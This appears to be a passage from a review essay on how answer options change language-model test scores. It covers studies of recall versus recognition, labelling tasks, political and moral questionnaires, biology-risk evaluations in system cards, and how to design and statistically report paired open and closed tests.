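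Some of the failures may also have been due to the form of the answer. Adding one worked example shrank the loss from pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The instruction to answer in a few words was in English even when the passage was not. A pruned model that replied in English would have scored zero, and an example in the right language would have corrected this.

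The results also come from small, heavily pruned models. The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, but in the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning harmed choosing an answer at least as much as writing one. Those models seem to have lost the ability to find the answer at all.

### Words for relatives

*Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested models on words for relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, with no passage to read. Many of these words make distinctions that English does not. In Hindi, for example, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*. Five models wrote birthday greetings and wedding invitations to relatives whose exact relationship the prompt stated. Two of the models also chose the right word from four options.

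GPT-OSS-120B picked the right word in 68 of 75 valid cases (90.7%) but used an accepted word in only 36.0% of its messages for the same cases. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right word in 60 of 77 cases and used an accepted word in 24.2% of its messages. If GPT-OSS-120B had picked the right word in 36.0% of cases and chosen at random in the rest, it would have scored about 52% with options, so chance explains less than a third of the gap between its two scores.

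Llama's gap is harder to interpret because of the Korean results. Llama picked the right word for every Korean relationship but scored zero when writing, because none of its 162 Korean messages contained any Korean script. It mostly wrote Korean words in Latin letters, mixed with English explanations. The closed task avoided this problem because it required only a letter from A to D. In Hindi and Tamil, where Llama used the right scripts, its gaps were 37 and 21 points.

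Script does not explain GPT-OSS-120B's results, because all its messages used the requested script and its gap was at least 42 points in every language. Spelling might explain some of the gap, because the scoring program accepted only listed forms. But the model also used the wrong words. It called a maternal grandmother *dadiji*, the Hindi word for a father's mother, and wrote the Korean *halmeoni* where the answer key required *oe-halmeoni*. The Korean answer may not always be a mistake, because Koreans often address a maternal grandmother as *halmeoni*.

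The wrong options were not chosen to be close in meaning to the right one. One item asked for the Hindi word for a father's younger brother, and the wrong options were the words for a nephew, a father's elder brother and a mother's sister. A model that would normally write *dadiji* for any grandmother might pick the right word because *dadiji* was not on the list. In that case, the model had stored the right word but ranked *dadiji* above it. A model could also have ruled out the other three words without knowing the right one. Pardasani and Singh suggest adding wrong options that are closer in meaning and lists without the right answer, which would help tell these explanations apart.

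### New words in Chinese

*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 recent Chinese expressions. The models first wrote a definition of each expression, then did a second task with it, usually a four-option question. Every model scored higher on the second task. The best model, Kimi K2.5, scored 67.7% on the definitions and 81.9% on the second task.

The two tasks test different things, so the difference between their scores is not a true open-closed gap. For words with a new meaning, Gemma 3 4B saw four sentences that used the same word, three in its usual sense and one in the new sense, and had to pick the odd one out. For example, the Chinese expression for "fish farming" can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. The model picked the right sentence 91.0% of the time but could define only 19.3% of these words. A reader can notice that a sentence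 is not about fish without knowing what the expression means in it, so the options probably supplied many of the correct answers.

Other tasks had no options. In one, models had to restore phrases that Chinese internet users had replaced with similar-sounding characters. Kimi K2.5 correctly explained that one such expression stood for a phrase meaning "to lose one's wits", but when asked for the original phrase, it wrote a related word meaning "dementia". It failed to restore 27.9% of the Chinese homophones that it could explain. Across models, most failures of this kind were paraphrases. In the "dementia" example, the model clearly had the right phrase, because its explanation identified it. It may have misunderstood the request, in which case the error came from a task demand and not a lack of knowledge.

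Zhao and colleagues also argue that the knowledge was present in many cases where three leading models had failed to define an expression. When they added one sentence that used the expression, the models could define 37% to 50% of these difficult items. But a sentence can reveal the meaning of an unfamiliar word, so the improvement does not show that the models had stored the definitions.

### Answers that a model never writes

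A model may also hold an answer that even extensive sampling does not find. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one:

K = correctly ranked pairs / (right answers × wrong answers)

They compared methods that use the model's output probabilities with a linear probe applied to the model's internal state after it has processed a question and a proposed answer. They call the model's knowledge hidden if the probe gives a clearly higher K than any of the output-based methods.

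One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three pairs. Ranking them by its probability of replying "True" when asked whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

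Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was 40% higher on average than that of the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. If the probe is reliable, a model's failure to write an answer in repeated sampling is weak evidence that the answer is missing from the model.

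The probe still had to be given the answer, so its success is also a form of recognition. It may have used clues to what a plausible answer looks like, although Gekhman and colleagues chose types of fact that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. It may also have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones partly by style, because the right answers in its training data came from greedy decoding, while the wrong ones came from sampling that made unusual replies more likely.

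Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a much smaller hint by prefilling only the first token of the right answer. They tested 16 open models on factual questions without a passage. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right first token had ranked second to fifth, and less than a third where that token had ranked below the top thousand. This fits the idea that a highly ranked answer is more likely to be stored in the model.

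A first token also hints at the answer. Someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. They used questions where the model's likely first tokens did not include the right one. Four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Under the usual correction for chance, this means they recognised the right start in about 20% to 33% of the questions. So the hint revealed some stored answers, but the models must have inferred others from the hint.

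Larger models also seem to store facts that they fail to write. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text preceding it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, however, such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when asked ordinary questions.

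The definitions exaggerate this difference. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of success on each test and question, independent of the others, 99% of the facts would count as stored and only 66% as recalled. Success on questions about the same fact is not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Reasoning provides better evidence that the facts are stored. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but not recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

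Experiments with invented facts offer more control, because a model cannot know them before the researchers teach them. *The Future of Facts* trained eight models on sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject wrong ones at well above chance while their written accuracy was still close to zero. They must have stored something about the facts, if only that two names belonged together.

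However, a model could recognize more than one answer as correct. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences, the models began to write the new ones but often still accepted the old ones. A test that offered only the old answer and unrelated ones could therefore be misleading about what the model would write when a user asked.

In some cases, the model more likely gets the answer from the options than from its memory. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers. For papers with at most two citations, its written answers were almost always wrong. When it had to pick the right author list from four, it scored 79% after correction for chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude, however, that the model mostly had the knowledge but could not retrieve it.

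That would mean GPT-4o had stored who wrote most of these obscure papers, which seems unlikely. The researchers searched two large public collections of training text and found that papers with so few citations hardly appeared in them, though GPT-4o's training data may differ. If the wrong lists combined people who had never worked together, the model could have picked the list of people who seemed most likely to have worked together.

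The researchers also tested more difficult distractors, each containing all but one of the real authors, and accuracy hardly changed. But this design can create a new shortcut. If the real authors are A, B and C and the distractors are ABX, AYC and ZBC, the right list is the only one whose names all appear in other lists. Accuracy fell when a real collaborator of the first author replaced one of the names, but it stayed far above chance. Hiding the paper's title would show how often the model can pick the right list from the options alone.

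### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may be unable to name the film's director. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model could still pick her name from a list.

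They trained six chat models on facts about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the sentences began with the name, and for others with the description. The researchers then gave the models each description and asked for the name. The table shows the range across the six models. (For written answers, the score is the share of the name's words that appeared in the reply.)

| Order in the training sentences | Writing the name | Picking the name from four |
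|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

The first row shows many recognition-only items. Guessing would give only about 25%, and the distractors were names from the same group of celebrities, so the models could not just pick a familiar one. In the second row, the models could write the name but did little or no better than chance at picking it from a list.

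Lin and colleagues explain both results by the way models recall these facts. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. If the training sentences also began with the name, a model can recall the description of each person in the four options and pick the one that matches. If the sentences began with the description, the model has trouble recalling anything from the names. In one case, it made up a fact that linked a wrong name to the description, then chose that name. It would have found the right name by answering the question directly, but the options led it to start from the names.

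In the name-first case, the list of options supplied the name, and the name let the model recall the fact it had learned. The rank and sampling tests would miss this knowledge because, as Lin and colleagues describe the original experiments, the right name was no more probable than a random one when the prompt began with the description. A low rank therefore shows that the model can't reach the answer from the question alone, but the model may still have stored something about it.

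Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in much larger models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text and 74.0% when the question reversed it. With answer options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. When GPT-5 had to write the answer, reasoning reduced the gap between the two orders from about 9 points to 2. A model that reasons can propose several names of its own and check each against the facts it has stored, much as Lin and colleagues' models seem to have done with the names on the list.

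## Labelling and opinion questions, where the options define the answer

Many labelling tasks have no correct answer independent of the options, because their categories are conventions. If a tester asks which emotion a text expresses, "dismay" may be a good reading, but it will count as wrong if the tester's scheme only has "sadness". Another scheme might treat dismay as a separate emotion. The list of options defines which distinctions count, so removing it takes away part of the question. A factual question, such as which organ of the body is the largest, stays the same without its options because the answer is skin whether or not it is listed.

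### Naming the emotion in a text

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* shows how much the list of labels matters. The researchers tested seven models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 Reddit comments that annotators had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category. One prompt asked for an emotion word without listing any. Another listed all 28 labels, and a third listed only anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral.

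| Prompt | Replies that matched no label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 18.5% to 49.3% | 8.2% to 16.1% |
| 28 labels | 1.0% to 19.4% | 20.6% to 26.5% |
| Seven labels | 0.2% to 5.1% | 35.9% to 43.9% |

(The accuracies in the last two rows leave out the smallest model, which did worse.)

The scoring program was fairly lenient. It accepted a label inside a longer reply and, when the prompt didn't list the labels, it also accepted a set of synonyms. The researchers read the unmatched replies but don't report how many were plausible emotion words and how many ignored the requested format. In one case, annotators had labelled the comment "Btw–I love your flair!" as love, and the model replied "Positive Emotional State".

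Listing the labels removed most of the mismatches for most models, but accuracy stayed low. This is partly because 35% of the comments are neutral. Without the list, models were asked for "the single emotion expressed", so a model that follows the prompt will rarely answer "neutral". Even when the prompt listed all 28 labels, every model scored lower than a program that always answered "neutral" would have. The best model must have mislabelled at least a quarter of the neutral comments. The point at which a mild remark counts as expressing an emotion is also a convention, and a model can't work it out from the label names.

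Using fewer labels raises scores mostly because confusing similar emotions no longer counts as an error. When the researchers converted the models' answers from the 28 labels to the seven broad ones, the scores were about as high as when they asked for the broad labels directly.

Linear probes trained on the models' internal states recovered the 28 labels better than the models' answers did. Averaged over the labels, F1 was 0.36 to 0.40 for the probes and at most 0.29 for the models' answers. But as in Pecher and colleagues' study, the probes had learned from labelled examples, which the prompts did not include.

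### Definitions and worked examples

Human annotators usually work from a codebook, which defines each category, describes the setting and gives worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts. The first is for deciding whether a chat message in a game contains a promise. The other two are for classifying how deeply a player reasons about the other players. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

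They compared the models' labels with those of two human annotators, using only the messages on which the two had agreed. The table shows the results for GPT 5.4. (The third row follows from the gains they report.)

| Prompt | Promises | Reasoning in a voting game | Reasoning in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line category description | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Codebook without examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
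| One-line description and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Codebook with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The study's main result, 82% to 88% agreement with human annotators, comes from the last row. This range fits only GPT 5.4, although Çelebi and Penczynski attribute it to all four models they tested. The other three, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models, scored between 68% and 87%. Agreement would probably be lower if the test included the messages that divided the annotators.

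Detailed instructions mattered most for the levels of reasoning, which are technical categories that a model is unlikely to know from everyday language. In the voting game, the category definitions accounted for 58% of the explained variation in accuracy. For promises, the choice of model accounted for 98%.

Formatting mattered much less. Changing the format had a significant effect in 12 of 48 comparisons with one-line descriptions, but in only 2 of 48 with the written-out codebook. This fits the view that vague prompts cause much of the sensitivity to format. Reasoning did not reliably substitute for definitions. With the one-line description, it raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 19.7 points in the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points in the voting game. With the codebook, it made no significant difference.

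The full definitions raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises by one point, but 21 worked examples raised it by almost 17. The annotators probably used the word "promise" in a particular way, which the examples conveyed better than the definitions. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that promises need little explanation because models already know the concept, but if the model had already shared the annotators' idea of a promise, the examples would have added little.

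### Mistakes that better instructions leave in place

The word "toxic" causes the same problem. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It might count as toxic under an online game's rules, but it is not hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) also tested how well instructions can correct a model's idea of a word such as "toxic". In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, they had nine models label 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, whose makers defined toxic, hateful or offensive language differently. The first prompt only named the category. Later prompts added definitions, labelled examples or both. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the initial mistakes, and 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%.

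The researchers describe these decisions as sticky, but the models did respond to definitions. Adding the dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. There were only two possible labels, so each change either corrected a mistake or created one, and the definition must have corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. It therefore corrected about a third of the original mistakes, in line with the overall figure. The net gain was small as much because of the new mistakes as because of the old ones that remained.

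Some of the models' apparent mistakes may come from the human labels. A definition written for comments on Fox News articles produced slightly higher average accuracy (82.6%) than the data's own official definitions. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the human labels may sometimes fit another definition better than the official one. In those cases, a model that followed the official definition would be marked wrong.

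The codebooks corrected far more mistakes. Replacing the one-line description with the full codebook and examples cut GPT 5.4's mistakes by 56% to 70%, depending on the task. The difference from the toxicity study could be due to the length of the codebooks, which ran to 1,000 words or more, to GPT 5.4 being newer than any model in that study, or to familiar words being harder to redefine than technical terms. For promises, the full codebook cut the mistakes of the smaller GPT 5.4-nano by only 28%.

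Casanova and colleagues found some support for this last explanation. They asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The models' stated confidence did not help detect a wrong definition, since it averaged 88% with the right definitions and 85% to 91% with definitions from other datasets.

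### People under changed instructions

People also label differently when their instructions change. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave five open models and paid annotators the same variations of an instruction. The annotators rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it, and ten people labelled each text under each version of the instruction.

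New sets of labels, such as synonyms or a scale with more steps, shifted the answers of both people and models, as one would expect if labels are part of the question. Misspelling the labels or reversing their order shifted models' answers more than people's. But reversing the labels also significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling them changed which emotions people chose.

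Li and colleagues measured each shift on a scale where 0 means the answers had the same distribution as under the original instruction. The average was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for models. The human figure hardly varied across versions, so most of it is probably chance variation between small groups. The models' figure varied four times as much.

However, the researchers chose the versions for the human study because they changed the models' answers either a lot or very little. This guaranteed a wide range of effects on the models, but not on people. Choosing versions for their effect on people might have led to a different result. For instance, asking for careful answers affected people much more than models.

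### Political questions with and without a forced choice

Questions about opinions or values have no answer key, unlike labelling tasks, where the annotators' choices at least provide one. If a model disagrees that "the rich are too highly taxed", no fact makes that answer wrong, so the tester can only record it.

Early studies often used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that ten of twelve such studies had pressed the models to pick an option. When they presented the options to ten models without this pressure, four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 76% of the statements. Of 100 invalid replies they read, 63 argued both sides and 6 were refusals.

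They also had two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, take a clear stance in a longer text such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in these texts with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with when picking an option, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Random instability would have produced switches in both directions, so one format must have favoured agreement or the other must have favoured disagreement. Röttger and colleagues describe the written answers as generally more right-wing and libertarian. The shift towards disagreement could explain this, because a model that stops agreeing with left-wing statements will seem to move right.

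Newer models also give different results in different formats. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using five-point scales and free text. For the seven open-weight models, the answers in the two formats were on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the free text was graded. Three of the ten models also served as graders, and in a hand-checked sample, their combined grade was on the same side as the human grade only 80.5% of the time.

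Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also swapped politically loaded terms, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The open-weight models changed sides in 24.0% of the pairs when given answer options and in 9.8% when answering freely. Of the three closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of the pairs with options, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

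Such terms carry a political message, so these shifts differ from those caused by a colon or a capital letter. The models' answers also moved towards the user's side when the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. A questionnaire that gives no information about the user records only one position in the range that the model will express.

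### Are opinions less stable than facts?

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three factual tests (MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge) with three sets of questions on values and politics. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, always with options. For each question, they counted how often the model's most common answer y appeared across N versions of the prompt:

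C = max n(y) / N

A model that gives the same answer to every version gets 1. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style questions.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
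| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The consistency of 0.485 in the first row looks suspicious. On a factual question, the most common answer appears at least as often as the right one, so average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy. The models would therefore have got fewer than half of the factual questions right when the options moved, even though one of the tests was school science.

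The scoring may instead have compared the option letters rather than the options themselves. If so, a model that chose the same option after reordering would have looked inconsistent because the letter had changed. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted changed labels back to the original ones. For reordered options, they say only that they tracked the correct answer where there is one, and belief-style questions have none.

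Without that row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so opinions are still somewhat less stable. Part of this gap may come from the scales, because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change of answer even though the opinion is nearly the same. Options on a factual test are rarely that close in meaning.

### Option order in moral judgements

Option order can make a language model appear to have moral values. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave language models similar scenarios, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that the models' preferences were broadly similar to people's. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's test with Llama 2 7B and got almost the same results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)",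 nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

They traced this to the way Takemoto's program had built the scenarios. Case 1 favoured the larger group about three-quarters of the time, and it also favoured older people and men more often than Case 2 did. A model that leaned towards Case 1 for any reason would therefore seem to favour all three groups. With the new labels, Llama almost always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer, so it seemed to favour smaller groups, younger people and women.

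Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios so that each kind of person appeared equally often on both sides. One version of the model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of the scenarios, and most of its apparent preferences were near zero. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still had preferences on several dimensions, though many differed from those in the original study.

Balancing removes the false average preference but doesn't make individual answers stable. When the labels were changed to (A) and (B), 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers reversed or became invalid, and 37% did when "Case 2" was put before "Case 1". A model that chose at random between two cases would change its answer about half the time. Llama 3.1 70B therefore responded to the content, but a single answer from it is weak evidence of what it would choose if the labels or order changed.

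### What a forced choice can establish

Questionnaires do measure something repeatable. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on the other runs correctly identified which model had given a set of answers about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was right up to 78% of the time.

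But repeatable answers could come from a habit rather than a value. Shao and colleagues always presented the items in the same order, and a model that favours a certain point on the scale would do so in every run. Their results show that the answers differ reliably between models, but don't explain why. A second prompt with the same meaning preserved much of the pattern but changed some scores.

The models also left 13.3% of the items without a valid answer after up to five attempts, and DeepSeek V3.2 left 37.8%. Items about extraversion and emotional stability were among those they most often failed to answer. Because the researchers kept the first valid answer, the scores can make a model seem more willing to describe itself than it was. A tester who forces a choice on every item can't see which items a model would have left unanswered.

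*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a practical way to compare many models in a fixed format, but says the results describe a model's position on that test, not its unconstrained political reasoning. The study also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. That supports a claim about questionnaires in general, but tests with the same kind of options can share the same bias. To show that a score reflects how a model treats political subjects elsewhere, a researcher would have to compare it with what the model writes when it isn't given a scale.

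A tester also cannot simply correct for the format. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that researchers disagree on whether forced choice makes models' values look weaker or stronger than free text does, and that one study found the two formats fairly consistent. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular setting. The experiments in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) follow a similar approach, replacing survey items with open-ended requests modelled on real chat logs.

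A forced choice is the right test when the model's job is to choose from fixed options. If a company uses a model to fill in five-point ratings, a test on a five-point scale measures the behaviour that matters, provided the test uses the company's own wording and option order.

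## How to design and report a test

Testers have to decide what a score is for before they can choose between open and closed questions.

If the score is supposed to predict how useful a model will be, test questions should take the same form as users' questions. Balepur and colleagues advise benchmark designers to first define the ability they want to measure and, if it matches a real task such as programming, to test that task directly. Popular test collections have often used multiple choice instead. Balepur and colleagues found that it made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

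When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, a failure is reassuring only if it occurs in the format in which the model does best, because a model that fails in free text may still know the answers. That is usually the format with answer options, but some models do better without them, so a careful tester tries both. A pass with options is harder to interpret, because the model may have found the answer by eliminating the wrong options, and a person planning harm would have no such list to give it.

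To say which of two models is better, a tester needs a ranking that stays the same when the form of the test changes. If the ranking changes, the tester can only say which model is better at one kind of task.

### A safety decision based on both forms

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers four biology tests, two closed and two open.

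| Test | Form | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Closed | 22.1% (median expert) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Closed | 80% (expert consensus) | Just above if refusals count as right, below if they don't |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Open | 54% (expert consensus) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

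OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category that triggers extra safeguards. The closed tests support this decision much better than the open ones. A rule that required expert-level scores on all four tests would have led to the opposite decision. The card gives no formula for combining the scores, but OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model could do, which implies that the best results should count most.

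Refusals matter as much as form on the tacit knowledge test. Counting them as wrong understates the model's ability if it refused questions it could have answered, and counting them all as right probably overstates it. The expert baseline lies between the two scores, so the test can't show whether the model's ability is above or below that baseline.

The card does not show how much of the contrast comes from the answer options, because the tests use different questions and different baselines. An expert at the 80th percentile is harder to beat than a median one. The closed tests may also differ from each other in format. A median expert score of 22.1% would be below chance on an ordinary four-option test. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, also uses multiple-response tests, in which the model must select every correct answer, and this may be one of them. Accepting or rejecting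 five statements gives 32 possible responses, so a random response would be right about 3% of the time.

OpenAI made the open-ended version of ProtocolQA from 108 multiple-choice questions, so it could have directly measured the gap in scores between the two formats. It describes the open-ended version as harder and more realistic, but reports no multiple-choice score for comparison.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, made a paired comparison. They asked seven models, all with web access, which software would suit a given biological task. They asked each of the 61 questions once with 53 options and once with none. On the 32 questions about general functions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with options, and all seven scored slightly lower without them. Guessing explains little of the scores with options, since a random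 pick from 53 is right about 2% of the time if only one is correct, though some questions had several correct options. Eliminating wrong answers from such a long list is also laborious, which may help to explain why the gap was small.

The other 29 questions described design goals that carried some risk. Scores were lower, and most of the proprietary models often refused to answer or triggered a content filter. Lee and colleagues show these cases separately from wrong answers, so readers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

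Many other safety tests use only one question form or score only one, so their results can't be used to calculate an open-closed gap. The research group Epoch AI examined developers' reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that closed, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI defends such tests as the only kind that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one set of hazard tests in which the multiple-choice questions received numerical scores but the open ones received only a qualitative assessment.

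### A paired test with 100 questions

Suppose a tester puts the same 100 questions to a model in both forms, with four options in the closed form, and gets these results:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong with options | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The open-closed gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. The tester can estimate how much of it is luck from the 20 wrong picks. Random picking among four options produces one right pick for every three wrong ones, so about 20/3 = 6.7 of the right picks were probably lucky. By this estimate, luck doesn't explain the other 13.3 points of the gap. The usual correction for chance gives the same result, lowering the closed score from 80% to 73.3%, which is 13.3 points above the open score.

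Raman and colleagues' formula for exploitation splits the same gap evenly, with 10 points in each part. It assumes that the model would guess on all 40 questions it could not answer in free text and get 10 right by luck. The usual correction assumes that the model recognised some of those 40 answers and guessed on fewer questions. A report should therefore name the formula it uses.

McNemar's test shows whether the 20-point gap could be a chance result. It ignores the 70 questions with the same result in both forms, because they give no information about which form is easier. If the form made no difference, the other 30 would split about evenly, 15 to 15. The test measures how far the actual split is from that, where b is the number right only with options and c the number right only without them:

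χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 5)² / 30 = 13.3

(This equals the number of points left after the correction for luck only by coincidence.) Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 13.3 or more about three times in 10,000. OpenAI uses an exact version of this test to compare two models on the same prompts, and it works equally well for comparing two forms of a question.

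McNemar's test compares the raw scores, so with enough questions it would detect a gap caused only by lucky guesses. To test for a gap beyond luck, the tester can score each closed answer 1 if it is right and −1/3 if it is wrong, then subtract 1 if the open answer is right. These differences average 13.3 points, with a standard error of about 5.8 and a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 25 points. The options probably helped by more than luck, but 100 questions are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

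The tester should publish all four counts, because different results can produce the same scores. If the model got 40 questions right in both forms, 40 only with options and 20 only without them, its scores would still be 80% and 60%. But McNemar's test statistic would be 6.7 instead of 13.3, and adding the options would have made the model miss 20 questions it could otherwise answer.

A paired test also depends on the two versions having the same meaning. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, used language models to rewrite multiple-choice questions in other forms and to check the rewrites. Human annotators reviewed a sample and judged that about 92% of the rewrites preserved the intended answer. If 8 of the 100 open questions in the example had a faulty reference answer, they could account for up to 8 points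 of the gap. Liu and colleagues also wrote three paraphrases of each version and counted the version as solved only if the model answered at least two correctly, so the result depends less on any one wording.

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to make scores depend less on the form of the question.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A second model, and many unsuitable questions to remove | The question is vague, or the matcher accepts a vague reply |
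| Reasoning before the options appear | Two steps per question | The model reasons again once it sees the options |
| "None of the above" | Replacing an option in every question | The model favours or avoids the phrase itself |
| Several prompt templates | A full run for each template | All the templates share the same fault |
| Choosing the format per question | Training a program to choose | The program makes use of the right answer |
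| Training across formats | New training data and access to the model | The model improves only on similar questions |

Answer matching is the most thorough remedy for a test of free-text ability, because it removes the options altogether. When Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models, it cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because the models wrote longer replies when the questions included options. The rankings also changed little across three different matchers. However, testers must drop every question that is too vague without its options, and answer matching doesn't suit translation, summaries or other tasks with many acceptable results. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside it, because a model that does well only under answer matching may be exploiting weaknesses in the matcher.

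Delaying the options keeps the marking simple, since the final reply is still a letter. It suits models whose reasoning the tester can switch off for the last step. Chandak and colleagues argue that adding "None of the above" pushes a model towards judging each option separately, because one of the other answers is no longer guaranteed to be right. The tester has to make the phrase the correct option in some questions, or models could ignore it without losing marks. The results for those questions should be reported separately, because a model that picks the phrase too often will do well on them and badly on the rest.

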